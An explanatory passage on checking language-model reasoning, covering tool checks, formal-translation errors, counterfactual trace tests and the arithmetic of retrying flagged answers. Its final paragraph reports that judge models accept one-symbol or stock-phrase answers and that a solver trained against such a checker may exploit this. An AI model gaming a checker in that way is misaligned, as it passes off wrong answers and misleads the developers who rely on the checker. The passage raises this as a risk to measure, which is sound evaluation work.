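Tools are reliable on the part of the problem they cover. A program that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on will find 8 and rule out every smaller number, regardless of the model's own answer. If the model has misread "divided by 3" as "divided by 4", the program will correctly solve the wrong problem and find 18. A formal proof that 18 is the smallest such number would also pass. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which studies lightweight checks made while a model is writing, similarly distinguishes claims that a tool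 can test from steps that require broader interpretation. It suggests training models to state more of their intermediate claims in a form that tools can test.

Translating the question into formal language therefore needs its own check. The model can translate the question twice and compare the versions, but both can contain the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests whether using two different formal languages makes this less likely. On one set of programming tasks, 25.23% of pairs of wrong translations agreed when both used the same language, compared with 21.88% when the languages differed. On a second set, agreement fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. Using two languages makes shared mistakes less common but doesn't eliminate them, so a person should still compare the formal statement with the question when the answer matters.

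Another way to test a trace is to change the question. Hegde's method turns the trace's calculation into a small program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the new question. In the ducks problem, raising the price from $2 to $5 makes the program give $205, but the model answered $450. This mismatch is a sign that the original calculation may be wrong. Of the 847 traces this method could test, 31.6% were correct. Among those where the two results matched, 60.6% were correct. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since 45.5% of correct traces also had one, often because the model got the new question wrong. A model that makes the same mistake on both versions will also pass the test.

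Checking for one specific feature can also work better than asking the model for another overall judgment. Jin and colleagues reduced the disagreement between two answers to a single visual feature, then had the model look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that had passed and rejected 12.1% of the right ones. The likelihood ratio for an answer that survives is only about 1.2, but the check at least draws some evidence from the image.

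### What to infer from a trace full of checks

A long series of confirmations is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the number of checks depends on the model's training and the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the work. On AIME 2025, everything Qwen3-8B wrote after its first candidate answer raised its accuracy by only 3 points. A user will usually learn more by comparing the model's restatement of the problem with the original and testing the final answer against every condition, including words such as "smallest" and "all". Explicit doubts that the model never resolves are also worth checking, since answers without hedging were right more often in Pandey and colleagues' tests.

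The value of an independent check depends partly on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic formulas and school mathematics than on questions of fact. Checking a solution by substituting it into an equation is often easier than solving the equation, but a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it by thinking about it again. Looking up a factual answer in a reliable source is a better check.

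Anyone evaluating a model should report how often its checks pass right answers and how often they pass wrong ones. Overall agreement with the truth can make a useless check look good, because a check that approves everything is correct whenever the answer is right. The finding that most checks are confirmatory doesn't show whether they work either, since a perfect check would also confirm most answers if most were right. About 80 wrong answers are enough to estimate a 70% pass rate to within 10 percentage points. These wrong answers should be the model's own where possible, since planted errors may be easier to catch.

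A developer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If a second attempt repairs a fraction R of wrong answers and damages a fraction D of right ones, replacing every flagged answer helps only if the share of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds

D / (R + D)

In Hegde's experiment, retries corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers that were flagged and spoiled 74.6% of the right ones. At those rates, retrying breaks even only if about 85.9% of flagged answers are wrong, and 87.6% were. The retries corrected 58 answers and spoiled 50, a net gain of 8 out of 1,319 questions. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 with the same number of retries, because the model rarely solved a problem it had just failed. A stronger model, a tool or a person might make better use of the same flags.

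Checkers that work well in tests can become less reliable when a model trains against them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. A solver rewarded for a checker's approval may find such weaknesses. Developers therefore need to keep measuring how often the checker accepts wrong answers throughout training, using correctness labels that don't come from the checker.
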